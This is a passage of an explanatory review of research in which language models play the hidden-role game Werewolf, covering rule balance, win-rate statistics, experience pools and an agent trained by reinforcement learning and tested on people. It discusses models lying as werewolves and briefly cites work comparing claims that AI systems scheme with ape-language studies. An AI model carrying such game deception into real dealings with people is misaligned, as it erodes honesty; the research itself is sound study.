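# Language models playing Werewolf against themselves: the 2023 results and how far they carry over to human players

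## The game of Werewolf and what playing against oneself can measure

Werewolf is a party game about lying and catching liars. A few players, the werewolves, know who their teammates are and pretend to be ordinary villagers. Everyone else knows only their own role and has to find the werewolves by talking and voting. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, created the game in 1986 as Mafia, a name many people still use. Andrew Plotkin added the werewolf theme in 1997.

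In 2023 researchers began to play Werewolf with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The game appealed to them because players must weigh each other's claims and make their own to do well, but the rules determine who wins, so no judge has to grade the conversation. Early experiments often put the same model in every seat, which made games easier to run because they needed no volunteers or rival model. Researchers could then count the share of games that one side won, though it is less obvious what that share measures.

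### The rules, and how much they decide

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Zelai Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024; first posted in October 2023) uses a seven-player version of the game. Two players are werewolves. The other five form the village side: a seer, a doctor and three plain villagers. Play starts at night, when the werewolves secretly pick someone to kill. The seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The doctor picks someone to protect, possibly themselves, without knowing whom the werewolves chose. If the doctor protects the werewolves' target, nobody dies.

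In the morning everyone hears who died. The survivors each speak once, in order, and may say anything. A werewolf can claim to be the seer, and the real seer can keep quiet. Then they vote, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game without revealing their role. The village wins when both werewolves are gone. The werewolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number, because the village can then no longer outvote them.

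Other studies use different rules. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Yuzhuang Xu, Wang and colleagues, September 2023), the earliest study of same-model play, replaces the doctor with a guard, who does much the same job, and adds a witch, who has one antidote and one poison per game. This leaves only two plain villagers, and the werewolves' goal is to eliminate them. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) has nine players, and its werewolves win by eliminating either all the plain villagers or all the special roles. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) adds an elected sheriff whose vote counts one and a half times, and eliminates nobody after a second tied vote.

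These choices change the odds considerably, and in a simplified game one can calculate the effect by hand. Suppose the game keeps seven players and two werewolves but has no special roles, starts at night, and has the village eliminate someone at random each day. The first night leaves six players, so the first vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/6. If it misses, three villagers and two werewolves remain, and the werewolves win when the next night leaves two of each. If it hits, five players remain, the next night leaves four, and the village finds the last werewolf with probability 1/4. If that vote misses, the following night leaves one villager and one werewolf, and the werewolf wins. The village therefore wins with probability 2/6 × 1/4, or 1 game in 12.

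Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, put the same reasoning into a formula. Let w(n, m) be the werewolves' chance of winning at the start of a day with n players alive, m of them werewolves. Then

w(n, m) = (n − m)/n · w(n − 2, m) + m/n · w(n − 2, m − 1).

The left-hand term covers a vote that eliminates a villager, and the right-hand term covers a vote that eliminates a werewolf. In both cases, one more villager dies that night. Small changes to the rules give quite different answers for the same seven players.

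| Rules (seven players, two werewolves, random elimination) | Village side wins |
|---|---|
| Night first, werewolves win at equal numbers | 1/12 (8%) |
| The same, but the village may choose to eliminate nobody | 2/15 (13%) |
| Day first | 8/35 (23%) |
| Night first, play continues until one side is gone | 3/8 (38%) |

In the second row, the village does best to skip its first vote. It then votes with five players alive and again with three, instead of with six and four, which raises its chance of eliminating a werewolf both times from 2/6 × 1/4 to 2/5 × 1/3. In the last row, the village gains from votes held when werewolves and villagers are equal in number, where the victim is chosen at random. Migdał also found that extra villagers can help the werewolf. When the game starts with a day and is played to the end, one werewolf among four players wins 37.5% of the time, but with five more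 villagers it wins about 41%.

A village that eliminates players at random wins that bare game 1 time in 12. No village can do better if every vote must eliminate someone and the werewolves never give themselves away. The argument comes from *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008). While villagers hold a majority, they can force a random elimination whatever the werewolves do. Everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the remainder when the total is divided by the number of survivors picks the victim. The werewolves can hold the village to those odds by behaving exactly as villagers would. The proof is for a day-first game, but it needs only a villager majority at each vote, which the seven-player village has at both of its votes.

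A village that beats these odds does so through information or protection. One lucky save by a doctor on the first night leaves seven players alive, as in the day-first game in the table, and nearly triples the village's chance of winning if the doctor never guesses right again. The seer matters more as the number of players grows. Braverman and colleagues showed that in a large game without a seer, a hidden group of about the square root of the number of players is enough for an even contest, whereas with one seer the hidden group has to be a fixed fraction of all players.

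A seer's knowledge does little for the other villagers unless the seer can share it. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran 270 six-player Werewolf games with discussion in *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games for language models, and then repeated the same deals without discussion. The werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. The seers still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the accuracy of the other villagers fell from 53% to 40%, about what a random vote would give. The werewolves still won 69% of games when each model had a private turn to reason in place of its turn to speak, so discussion had helped the villagers mainly by letting them hear one another.

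With good enough information, the village can become the favorite. *Game Arena* (2026) reports that the village won 73.4% of games between copies of a model under its standard rules. Its designers thought the seer and doctor were too strong together. They barred the doctor from self-protection and from consecutive saves, made tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated who speaks and votes first. Because the rules affect the balance this much, a village win rate of 30% could be good in one version of Werewolf and very poor in another.

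### Who sits in the other chairs

The players in these studies are usually agents. An agent is a language model combined with instructions, a memory of the game, and sometimes a separately trained component that chooses among possible moves. An agent's results depend on who else is playing, and several different arrangements of players have similar names.

In same-model play, every player is the same model or a copy of the same agent. This works well for comparing rules, which is what Game Arena used it for. Calculating perfect play is infeasible for a game played in free conversation, so the designers ran 500 games under each set of rules and compared the village's win rates. These rates measure how balanced the rules are only for the model they used.

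Same-model play can also test a change made to only one side. He and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself, read the records, and write itself a strategy guide. They then gave the guide only to the werewolves, whose win rate rose from 37% to 67% over 60 deals. This is decent evidence that the guide helps against an unaltered GPT-5-mini, but it doesn't show whether the guide helps against other opponents. The same method did little in two other hidden-role games.

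Self-play training improves an agent with data from games against itself or its earlier versions. The strategy guide is a light form of this, since only the instructions change, while heavier forms adjust the model itself. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a single model by having it play every werewolf and every villager, and the werewolves' win rate rises from about 55% to 72% after training. The meaning of that increase depends on who the villagers were. If the trained model played both sides, the same result would mean that the village's win rate fell from about 45% to 28%. Theory can't resolve this either, because the guarantee for self-play training applies to two-player zero-sum games, not to a game of seven people who are unsure who is on their team.

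In cross-play, agents that were developed separately play against each other. This can show which of two agents does better in the same role against the same opponents. Zelai Xu and colleagues paired five agents in a grid. For each pairing, five copies of one agent played the village and two copies of another played the werewolves, for 100 games. The results still depend on the opponents, so a single win rate doesn't measure a side's skill in general. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), one trained village side won 72% of its games when the model Kimi-K2.5 played the werewolves and 96% when the much smaller Qwen3-4B did.

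In mixed play, people and agents share a table, and what the game tests depends heavily on how many there are of each. When one person plays with six agents, the agents do most of the accusing and cast most of the votes, so the game mainly tests whether a newcomer can cope with, or exploit, the agents' shared habits. When one agent plays with six people, it has to follow human talk, win people's trust and survive their suspicion. Only this second arrangement directly tests whether an agent can join a human game. Zelai Xu and colleagues ran both, and also put a person in the agent's seat for comparison. Without that comparison, an agent's win rate of, say, 40% would be hard to interpret.

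### Why games against copies cannot rank a model

Every game of Werewolf has one winning side and one losing side. If the same model plays both sides and its villagers win a share p of the games, its werewolves win 1 − p. The average of the two win rates is therefore one half, regardless of how the model plays.

In Zelai Xu and colleagues' results, their agent played alongside six copies of itself and won 30% of games on the village side and 70% on the werewolf side, for an overall win rate of 50%. An agent that voted at random would also score 50% against its own copies. The overall rate is informative only when a different player joins the six copies, because only then can it differ from 50%.

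The figure for one side is not fixed in this way, but it mixes two things together. A rough model makes the trouble visible. Suppose the log-odds of a village win are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + v − u,

where b is the edge that the rules give the village, v is the village players' skill and u is the werewolves' skill. In same-model play v and u belong to the same model. Improve both by the same amount and p does not move at all. A low p might mean harsh rules, a poor detective or a superb liar, and more games of the same kind would not tell these apart.

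He and colleagues make the same point about their own data, and their results support it. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall rating of the ten models they tested. Against the other models, it won 89% of its games as the werewolves and 96% as the village. When it played against copies of itself, its werewolves won only 37%, the lowest figure of the ten, because they had to fool the best villagers in the field. Gemma3-12B ranked sixth overall, but its werewolves won 90% of their games against copies, the highest figure. Using werewolf wins in same-model play to measure deceit would have put the best werewolf side close to last.

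### How many games are enough

A win rate measured over a limited number of games also depends partly on luck. For a true win rate p and n independent games, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of measured win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. This margin is widest at p = 0.5, where it is about 14 percentage points for 50 games, the number Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues ran per experiment, and about 10 points for 100. *WereWolf-Plus* (2025) uses ten games per configuration, which gives a margin of about 31 points, so a side that won five of the ten could have a true win rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 games.

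Comparing two win rates is even harder because both are uncertain. When the rates are near 50%, the margin of error on their difference is about 20 points for two separate batches of 50 games and 14 points for two batches of 100. Many differences that look interesting are smaller than that. In He and colleagues' games against copies, Gemma3-27B's werewolves won 50% and Qwen3-1.7B's won 58%, over 60 deals each, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 37% to 67% with the strategy guide.

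The formula also assumes that games are independent, which is often untrue in this field. He and colleagues tested a method in which a model applied lessons from games it had lost to later ones, and they note that the 60 games in their test were therefore not independent. Human players also remember earlier games. Ten games with one volunteer are weaker evidence about people in general than one game each with ten volunteers, so the number of people matters as well as the number of games in mixed play.

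## Seven copies of GPT-3.5: the Tsinghua study of September 2023

Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether a language model could play Werewolf without being trained for the game. Seven copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model then behind ChatGPT, played as two werewolves, two plain villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed, so the agents could learn only from text in their prompts.

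The team reported that agents could benefit from records of earlier games and showed strategic behavior nobody had programmed. It also noticed that the werewolves began to behave differently once the village used the records, even though the werewolves had no access to them.

### How an agent decides what to say

A game soon produced more conversation than the model could process at once, so a program selected the text each agent saw. Each agent went through six steps before every statement or move.

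1. The program puts the 15 most recent messages into the prompt.
2. It scores messages from 1 to 5 by fixed rules and adds the highest scorers. A message that tells the agent its own role scores 5, an elimination 4, a claim or guess about someone's role 3, and the use of a potion 2.
3. The agent picks five questions from a list of nine prepared for its role and adds two of its own. The program searches the earlier conversation for possible answers, and the model writes a short reply to each question.
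4. The model writes a reflection, a few sentences on what it has noticed and what it should do.
5. The program looks up similar reflections from past games, and the model turns what it finds into one sentence of advice.
6. The model reasons step by step in private, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, and then speaks in at most two sentences.

The prepared questions supply much of the strategy. The werewolves' list has a question about which player may be the seer. The villagers' list has one about whether to believe a player who claims to be the seer, and every list has one about what might happen if the agent revealed its role. When the team let the model write all the questions itself, it produced much the same general ones for every role. The team concluded that the agents needed some human guidance on what to think about.

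To check that each step mattered, the team removed the steps one at a time and asked a human annotator to judge 50 sampled responses as reasonable or unreasonable. The complete agent gave reasonable responses more often than any reduced version. This is modest evidence, because the sample is small and the team mentions no second annotator and no blinding. The judgments also don't measure winning, since an agent can lose without showing any of the problems the annotator was looking for, such as invented facts, forgotten roles and odd moves.

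One of the team's examples shows how hard it is to grade a single move. With all six steps, the witch chose to poison Player 1. Without the reflection, it chose to poison Player 4, and without the private reasoning, it kept the poison for later. The team treats the last two choices as worse but doesn't say who the werewolves were.

### One complete game

The team published one full game. Players 1 and 2 are the werewolves. On the first night the seer, Player 4, checks Player 2 and learns that it is a werewolf, but tells everyone the next day that it has no clear suspicions. The witch poisons Player 1 on the second night without giving a reason, which leaves Player 2 as the only werewolf against five opponents. The seer accuses Player 2 on the second and third days, but declines to vote on the third. On the fourth day the seer calls itself a villager and again says it has no clear suspicions.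 The village eliminates Player 2 on the fifth day.

Agents could pass instead of voting, and they did so on 18 of 25 ballots over the first four days. The seer checked Player 3 three nights in a row and got the same answer each time. The guard chose to protect Player 4 three nights in a row, although the rules forbid protecting the same player on consecutive nights. On the fourth night, Player 2 killed nobody, although the game was still undecided.

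One game can't show how typical any of this was, but it suggests that these agents could easily have played better. If the villagers had believed their seer and voted accordingly, they would have won on the second day.

Because the same model filled every seat, a werewolf could blend in by producing the model's usual sentences. On the first day of this game, Player 2, a werewolf, and Player 7, a villager, made nearly identical speeches about sharing observations and not jumping to conclusions.

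### Trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership

Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues sorted the strategic behavior they saw into four kinds, and called it emergent because neither the rules nor the prompts contained instructions for it.

The researchers defined trust as treating another player as an ally based on evidence. They marked a cell in a seven-by-seven table when something one player said showed trust in another, but didn't count mere agreement. They published these tables for two five-day games, one played without past experience and one with records from 20 games. Trust grew during both games, and more of it was mutual in the second. One game of each kind is weak evidence about the effect of experience. Trust may also have grown simply because the seer learns more each night and has more to share.

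Confrontation covers any action against the other side, including the werewolves' nightly kill and the guard's protection, so an agent shows confrontation just by following the rules. In one example, a werewolf votes to eliminate a villager, and the guard and that villager both pass. The team interprets the passes as resistance to the werewolf. But passing was the most common vote in the complete game, and Player 2, a werewolf, passed on each of the first four days.

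Leadership means trying to steer the other players. One werewolf asks the seer to come forward, and another backs a false accusation and calls for a vote. Such attempts are easy to find in a transcript, but measuring their effect requires counting how often other players follow them. *WereWolf-Plus* later did this for elected sheriffs, who recommend someone to eliminate before a second vote. In its games without stored experience, no more than 6% of votes switched to the sheriff's choice. It used different models, and some voters must have already agreed with the sheriff, but a model that talks like a leader may still have little influence.

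Camouflage, meaning hiding one's identity or misleading others, is the most interesting of the four and the hardest to establish, because language models often state falsehoods for no purpose, which researchers call hallucination. The team tried to separate the two. If a werewolf claimed to be a villager or invented evidence against someone, they counted it as camouflage, since good human players do the same. They counted a villager's claim to have verified another player's role as hallucination, since villagers can't do that.

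That rule works for clear cases. The werewolves had their true role in the prompt, and claiming to be a villager suited their goal. Other cases are less clear. In the team's example of a useful invention, a seer who knows that Player 1 is a werewolf says that Player 1 had been talking a lot, which the seer could not have heard during the night. The team interprets this as a way to warn the others without revealing the seer's role. But in the complete game, a plain villager with no information to protect remarks that Player 1 "was very quiet during the night", which the villager could not have known either. If the model makes up such details even for players with nothing to hide, the seer's useful invention could be luck. A better test would count false statements by role and check whether they are more common where they help the speaker.

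The team also suggested asking a werewolf afterward why it had called itself a villager. In the sample answer, the werewolf talks about working with a teammate and staying hidden, which the team considers strong evidence that the lie was not a hallucination. This method seems weak to me because the question states that the model is a werewolf posing as a villager, and a model can then give a plausible reason whether or not that reason produced the original statement.

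The team also replaced "werewolf" with unrelated words such as "pretty girl", or with words of opposite meaning. They report similar behavior but give no counts. The agents therefore didn't depend on the word itself, but the structure of the game was unchanged, and a model trained on many descriptions of Werewolf and Mafia might recognize a secret group that kills at night under any name.

Research on apes had similar problems decades earlier. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares recent claims that AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, impressed observers by signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realizing it. Summerfield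 and colleagues ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include control conditions and consider more ordinary explanations first.

In the Tsinghua study, an agent that hid its role was following a strong hint. The moderator told each speaker to decide whether to reveal its identity, and told voters not to mention their role. The printed rules advised players to guard their role "unless you're cheating other players". The team says it left tips about the four behaviors out of the rules when studying them, but it mentions no such change to the moderator's lines or the prepared questions.

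Even a sensible vote may involve less reasoning than it seems to. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) took games between copies of one model and added a Jester, who wins alone if the others vote them out. A village of GPT-4.1 copies won all 11 of its games without the Jester and 35% with one. In the main set of games, GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day 60–70% of the time, and so lost at once, although their instructions warned them about this. A third possible winner would lower the village's win rate in any case, but the werewolves' mistake fits Mittal's explanation that the agents vote for whoever looks most suspicious, with little thought for what that player wants, a habit that looks like good reasoning in ordinary Werewolf.

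The excerpts show that GPT-3.5, with this much help, could produce statements that fit all four descriptions. That was worth knowing in 2023, because earlier Werewolf programs had mostly relied on fixed rules and sentence templates. The excerpts don't show how often the behavior occurred, whether it served a plan, or whether it led to wins.

### Learning from past games

The experience pool is a store of past responses, each filed with the reflection that preceded it and a score. Let T be the length of the game in days. Then

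score = 1,000 − T if the player's side won, and T if it lost.

In a four-day game, every response from the winners scores 996 and every response from the losers scores 4. The formula gives higher scores to quicker wins and slower losses.

In each game, all moves by players on the same side get the same score. If the complete game described above went into a pool, the seer's discovery of Player 2 would score 995, and so would its second and third checks of Player 3. The scores can separate good moves from bad ones only over many games, because good moves turn up more often in wins. Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are a sparse and indirect signal.

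To get advice, the program searches for stored reflections that closely resemble the agent's current one and keeps at most 50. It takes the response with the lowest score as a bad example and responses around the median score as possibly good ones. The model then describes in one sentence what the possibly good responses did that the bad one didn't.

The median is a strange choice for these scores because they fall into two clusters, just above zero for losses and just below 1,000 for wins. Suppose the search returns 11 responses, six of them from lost games. The median is then the score of the longest loss, so the agent would compare a quick defeat with a slow one and treat the slow one as the example to follow. If one more of the 11 had come from a win, the median would jump to the score of the slowest win. What counts as a good example can therefore depend on a single response. If the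 village loses most of its games, most of its good examples will come from defeats.

*WereWolf-Plus* kept the scoring formula but took the highest-scoring similar records instead. This avoids presenting losses as good examples whenever the search finds a win, but it favors the fastest wins, which may owe the most to luck. When a village of Doubao models used the pool, its precision in identifying roles rose from 0.46 to 0.48 against DeepSeek-V3 but fell from 0.89 to 0.66 against GPT-4o-mini. Each figure comes from ten games.

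### Fifty games per pool

For the main experiment, Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues built pools from 10, 20, 30 and 40 games and let only the village side use them. The werewolves were meant to provide constant opposition. The team ran 50 games in each condition and measured the village's win rate and the average game length.

| Games in the pool | Village win rate, compared with no pool | Length of game, compared with no pool |
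|---|---|---|
| 10 | Notably higher | Longer |
| 20 | Notably higher | Longer |
| 30 | Little changed | Clearly longer |
| 40 | Slightly higher | Shorter |

The team concluded that the agents could learn from experience but that the benefit became unstable with larger pools of it. The claim of instability is better supported than the claim of learning. With batches of 50 games, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 points, and the team would have needed roughly 190 games per condition to measure a gain of that size reliably.

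Three of the four pools did better than no pool, but this is also weak evidence that pools help, because all four were compared with the same no-pool games. If the pools had no effect, the five win rates would be equally likely to fall in any order. The no-pool rate would then be lowest or second lowest 2 times in 5, making at least three pools appear to help.

Repeating the games would still leave some luck in the results, because the team appears to have built only one pool of each size. A different set of 20 games might have worked better or worse.

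Game length is an even less certain measure of skill. The team reasoned that a weak village that survives longer is playing better, which makes sense for losses. But a village that catches both werewolves quickly is also playing well, and scores higher for it. The average length combines wins and losses, so the shorter games with the 40-game pool could mean faster victories or faster defeats. Separate averages for wins and losses would have shown which.

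Any real gain may also have come simply from reminding the agents to act. The prompt that produces the advice directs the model to focus on whether players acted or passed when they could vote, protect someone or use a potion. One resulting piece of advice was to "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis", and another was for the witch to use its drugs wisely. Neither contains much knowledge of Werewolf, but a reminder to vote could help a good deal when agents passed on most of their ballots. The team could have tested this by giving every villager that one sentence without the pool.

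A version that used GPT-4 appeared a month later in MetaGPT (2023), a software framework for building groups of agents. It recorded each player's true role and the final result alongside past actions, and it instructed the werewolves to impersonate special roles aggressively. The village played ten games without records of earlier games, ten with records of the first ten, and ten with records of the first 20. Its win rate and voting accuracy rose from each set to the next.

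MetaGPT argued that the extra wins couldn't be due to chance because voting had also improved. But both measures came from the same games, and a village that happens to face easy werewolves will vote more accurately and win more often. With ten games per condition, the margin of error on a difference between win rates is about 44 percentage points. The result is encouraging for that version of the method, but it can't confirm the original one, since the model, the rules and the contents of the pool had all changed. A game with reflection and experience cost about $7 to run, which helps explain why there were so few.

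### Werewolves that changed without learning

Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues at first assumed that the werewolves' capability would stay constant, because the werewolves used the same model and instructions in every condition and never saw a pool of experience. But when the team counted how often players disguised themselves, it found that villagers did so more when they had experience to draw on, and that the werewolves' use of camouflage varied with the size of the villagers' pool. The team concluded that a model's capability may change in response to that of the other players.

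The werewolves' prompts can explain this without any hidden learning. Each prompt contains what the villagers have just said, so when the pool changes the villagers' talk, it also changes the text the werewolf responds to. Longer games could add to the effect if the team counted camouflage per game, because a werewolf that survived an extra day had another day to lie. "Capability" is therefore too strong a word for what changed. A different number of lies shows that the werewolves behaved differently, but evidence of greater skill would require the same werewolves to do better against a different village.

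This problem weakens the experiment less than the team's own discussion suggests. A chess program that never learns still answers different openings with different moves, and players can measure themselves against it. Likewise, GPT-3.5 werewolves with fixed instructions are a legitimate test for villages with and without a pool. But the test can't show that a higher win rate comes from better detective work alone. The villagers may have become better at spotting werewolves, or their new way of talking may have led these particular werewolves into mistakes, in which case the gain could vanish against another model.

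Mittal found the same kind of spillover with newer models. Only the Jester kept written lessons after each game, and only its prompt changed. Yet with Llama-3.3-70B, every other role became less suspicious of the doctor, by 0.15 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the werewolves became slightly less suspicious of the Jester.

The lessons' effect on winning varied by model. The Jester's win rate rose from 30% to 70% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 40% to 60% with Llama-3.3-70B, but fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-4.1. Each rate comes from ten games, and if the lessons had no effect, a difference of 40 points or more in either direction would still occur about 18% of the time. When Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with about 30 games per condition and shuffled which player was the Jester, the lessons appeared to help, raising the win rate from 63% to 93%. Mittal credits the shuffling for the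 reversal, but the original drop was a difference of one game and may have been chance.

Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues called for future work to find an "invariant baseline", a fixed standard for judging agents that play in groups. Such a standard is hard to define for a game of conversation. Recorded werewolves would behave identically every time, but they couldn't answer an accusation. Besides average voting accuracy, MetaGPT reported accuracy in one fixed situation, with six survivors, two of them werewolves. This equalizes the odds of a random guess, but the conversations leading up to the vote can still differ. Another option is to test whether a gain holds against each of several different fixed opponents. Zelai Xu and colleagues soon used the Tsinghua agent as one of the baselines for their own agent.

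The team acknowledged that it had not built pools from human games or compared the agents' performance with that of humans, and it left both for later work. It had reason to think human records might help, because adding a few simple tips from human play to the prompt had helped the agents begin learning from experience in preliminary tests.

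## An agent trained against itself and then tested on people, October 2023

In October 2023 Zelai Xu and colleagues, a second group at Tsinghua, described an agent that learned by playing against itself, its earlier versions and a few preset characters, without using records of human games. They tested it on 80 people. For the version they presented in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they ran a new test on 160 people. Some groups of six people played with a single agent, which won about as often as a person in the same seat.

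This is the strongest early evidence that practice against other agents can prepare an agent to play with people. The 2024 version of the paper describes the result as human-level performance. Whether that description is fair depends on who the people were, how many games they played and how much one player can affect their side's chance of winning.

### Moves that opponents can predict

Zelai Xu and colleagues wanted to correct what they call intrinsic bias, a language model's habit of favoring certain moves for no strategic reason. GPT-4 can explain that the right way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time, but it favors rock when it plays. An opponent who notices can play paper every time, which would win half the rounds and lose a quarter against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly.

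The same habit appears in Werewolf. On the first night the werewolves know nothing about the other players, so they should choose a victim at random. A plain agent, which asks the model for one move and plays it, tends to kill player 0. If such werewolves attacked player 0 half the time when player 0 was on the village side, a doctor in another seat who always protected player 0 would save the victim 1 time in 3.

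If werewolves choose their victim at random, the doctor's best first move is to protect themselves. The victim is one of the five village players, so the doctor has a 1 in 5 chance of being chosen. Any other player might be a werewolf, so the chance that a given one is the victim is only 2 in 15. The plain agent protected itself 62% of the time and the trained agent 94%, which raises the chance of a save from 17.5% to 19.6%.

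In the third case, two players both claim to be the seer. If one is the real seer and the other a werewolf, a villager who can't tell them apart should still vote for one of them, since a random pick will be the werewolf half the time. The plain agent abstained with a probability of 0.69, much as the GPT-3.5 agents in the earlier study abstained in most votes. The trained agent abstained far less and voted for the impostor more often. Its first-night kills were also spread almost evenly.

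Copies of a plain agent rarely exploit these habits. A preference for killing player 0 does the werewolves little harm unless the doctor expects it, and a doctor played by the same untrained model has not learned to expect it. Play between copies can therefore hide a weakness that a person might spot after a few games.

### How the agent chooses

Before acting, the agent has the model record each surviving player's likely role, the reasons, the numbers of the messages used as evidence, and a confidence from 5 (a pure guess) to 10 (certainty). The agent then uses reliability scores to mark how far to trust what each player has said. This matters because a false claim to be the seer looks just like a true one.

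The model next proposes three moves. It lists votes and night actions all at once, but writes speeches one at a time and is told to make each strategically different from the earlier ones. Zelai Xu and colleagues tried up to five candidates and found that the fourth and fifth added little variety. Sometimes only three moves are possible, such as when two werewolves are choosing a victim and only three other players are left.

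A small neural network, which the researchers call the policy, makes the final choice. It receives the situation and the candidates as vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Let o be the vector for the situation after processing, aᵢ the vector for candidate i, and d the number of entries in each. In the usual form of this calculation, the probability of choosing candidate i is

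P(i) = exp(o · aᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(o · aⱼ / √d).

The agent is more likely to choose a candidate whose vector closely matches the situation, but it can still choose the others, which keeps it hard to predict.

GPT-3.5 writes every speech, and the network only chooses among the candidates. GPT-3.5's weights never change, so training can only alter how often the agent picks one kind of candidate over another. This limits how strange the agent can become. Copies of it might learn to treat certain sentences as signals, but only sentences that GPT-3.5 would have offered anyway. GPT-3.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so "no human data" here means no records of human games.

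### Training against a varied pool

The policy learned by reinforcement learning, a method that makes moves more likely when they lead to reward. In the 2023 version, every winner received 100 points and every loser lost 100. Players also received smaller rewards during the game. A villager gained a point for voting for a werewolf, lost one for voting for anyone else and got nothing for abstaining, while a doctor earned 5 points for saving someone. The earlier study's experience pool gave every move by the winning side the same score, whereas these rewards can distinguish a good vote from a bad one within a single game. They also build in the designers' opinion of what good play looks like.

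An agent that trains only against itself may cycle through strategies, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The researchers therefore used population-based training, drawing opponents and teammates from a pool of the current policy, its past versions, and plain agents instructed to play in a fixed style. Werewolves could be quiet followers, active contributors who pose as helpful villagers, or aggressive accusers. Village players could be secretive, could reveal their role once they had important information, or could play without special instructions. The researchers meant these characters as easy-to-make substitutes for the variety of human players.

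The researchers also trained an agent by self-play alone and tested it against the full agent. The self-play agent won 26% of games on the village side and 66% on the werewolf side. When the full agent played copies of itself, it won 30% and 70%.

This is weak evidence for the varied pool. At 100 games per figure, the margin of error on each four-point difference would be about 12 or 13 points, and reducing it to four points would take roughly 1,000 games per agent. The self-play agent averaged 46%, where an equally good player would have averaged 50%. Both agents also faced the full agent, which had played versions of itself throughout its training. The group never tested the self-play agent with people, so the experiment can't show that varied training helps with human players.

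### Against other agents

In the 2024 version's cross-play tournament, the full agent played against four others. One was the agent of Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues. Another, ReAct, prompts the model to reason and then act. ReCon, built for another hidden-role game called Avalon, also has it consider how a move will look to the other players. The last agent had a learned policy, like the full agent, but chose from 13 fixed actions such as "claim to be the Seer".

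The full agent had the best village record against all five werewolf sides, and the best werewolf record against all five village sides. Luck could strongly affect a single comparison based on 100 games, but it is a much less likely explanation for coming first in all ten. The main reservation is that Zelai Xu and colleagues had to adapt the rival agents to their own rules, which may have made those agents play worse. Each side also consisted of copies of one agent, so the tournament tested agents against strangers but never with strangers on their own side, as they would have in a human game.

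Removing parts of the agent one after another shows where its strength came from. Each reduced version played against the full agent.

| Version of the agent | Village side wins | Werewolf side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Without the learned policy | 23% | 61% |
| Also without several candidates | 22% | 61% |
| Also without role deduction | 16% | 54% |

Offering several candidates helped when the policy chose among them, but made almost no difference when the language model chose, presumably because it chose with the same bias.

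In a further test, the policy chose only the votes and night moves, and the language model chose what to say. This agent won 28% of games on the village side and 66% on the werewolf side, compared with 22% and 61% with no policy at all. Votes and night moves thus account for six of the eight points gained on the village side and five of the nine on the werewolf side. These differences are small, but if they are real, they help explain why the training might carry over to people. A doctor who protects the right player helps any village, while the effect of a persuasive speech depends much more on who is listening.

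The policy also helped models it had not trained with. Given candidates from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, it raised the win rate against the full agent from 23% to 35%. With LLaMA-7B the rate rose from 14% to 19%, and with ChatGLM-6B from 11% to 21%, although Zelai Xu and colleagues don't say which side these averages refer to. The policy doesn't seem to rely on GPT-3.5's exact phrasing, which is encouraging, but all of these models, unlike people, answered the same prompts.

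### Eighty people, each with six agents

In the 2023 test, each of 80 people played ten games with six agents. The researchers revealed the roles afterward, which gave people a chance to learn the agents' habits. They tested the full agent and three reduced versions. The plain agent in the last row below had no role deduction, no choice of candidates and no policy.

| Agents in the other six seats | Person wins on village side | Person wins on werewolf side | Average |
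|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 27% | 63% | 45% |
| Without the learned policy | 36% | 71% | 54% |
| Also without several candidates | 35% | 75% | 55% |
| Plain agent | 42% | 80% | 61% |

People won less often when they played with full agents instead of plain ones. The change improved their teammates as well as their opponents, since a person on the village side had four agents as teammates and a person on the werewolf side had one. The lower win rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the full agents outplayed people.

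The averages avoid this problem. A seventh copy of the agents already at the table would average 50%. People averaged 61% with the plain agents and 45% with the full agents. The published figures suggest about 100 games on each side for each kind of agent, which gives these averages a margin of error of about 6 points. People were therefore clearly more useful to their side than another plain agent would have been, and either as useful as another full agent or slightly less so.

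A person could do slightly worse than a seventh copy of the agent without being a weaker Werewolf player, because the other six players had identical habits and the person was the only newcomer. Only about ten people seem to have contributed to each figure, so a few unusually good or bad players could have changed it.

Zelai Xu and colleagues also argued that the full agent was harder to exploit, writing that people's results improved over the ten games against the reduced versions but stayed relatively even against the full agent. However, people seem to have learned something about both the plain agent and the full one, since their win rates with each rose from the first five games to the last five. On the village side, the rate rose from 32% to 52% with the plain agent and from 22% to 32% with the full one. On the werewolf side, it rose by 12 points with the plain agent and by 10 with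 the full one. Each half contains about 50 games, so chance could easily explain why one rise was larger than another.

### One agent among six people

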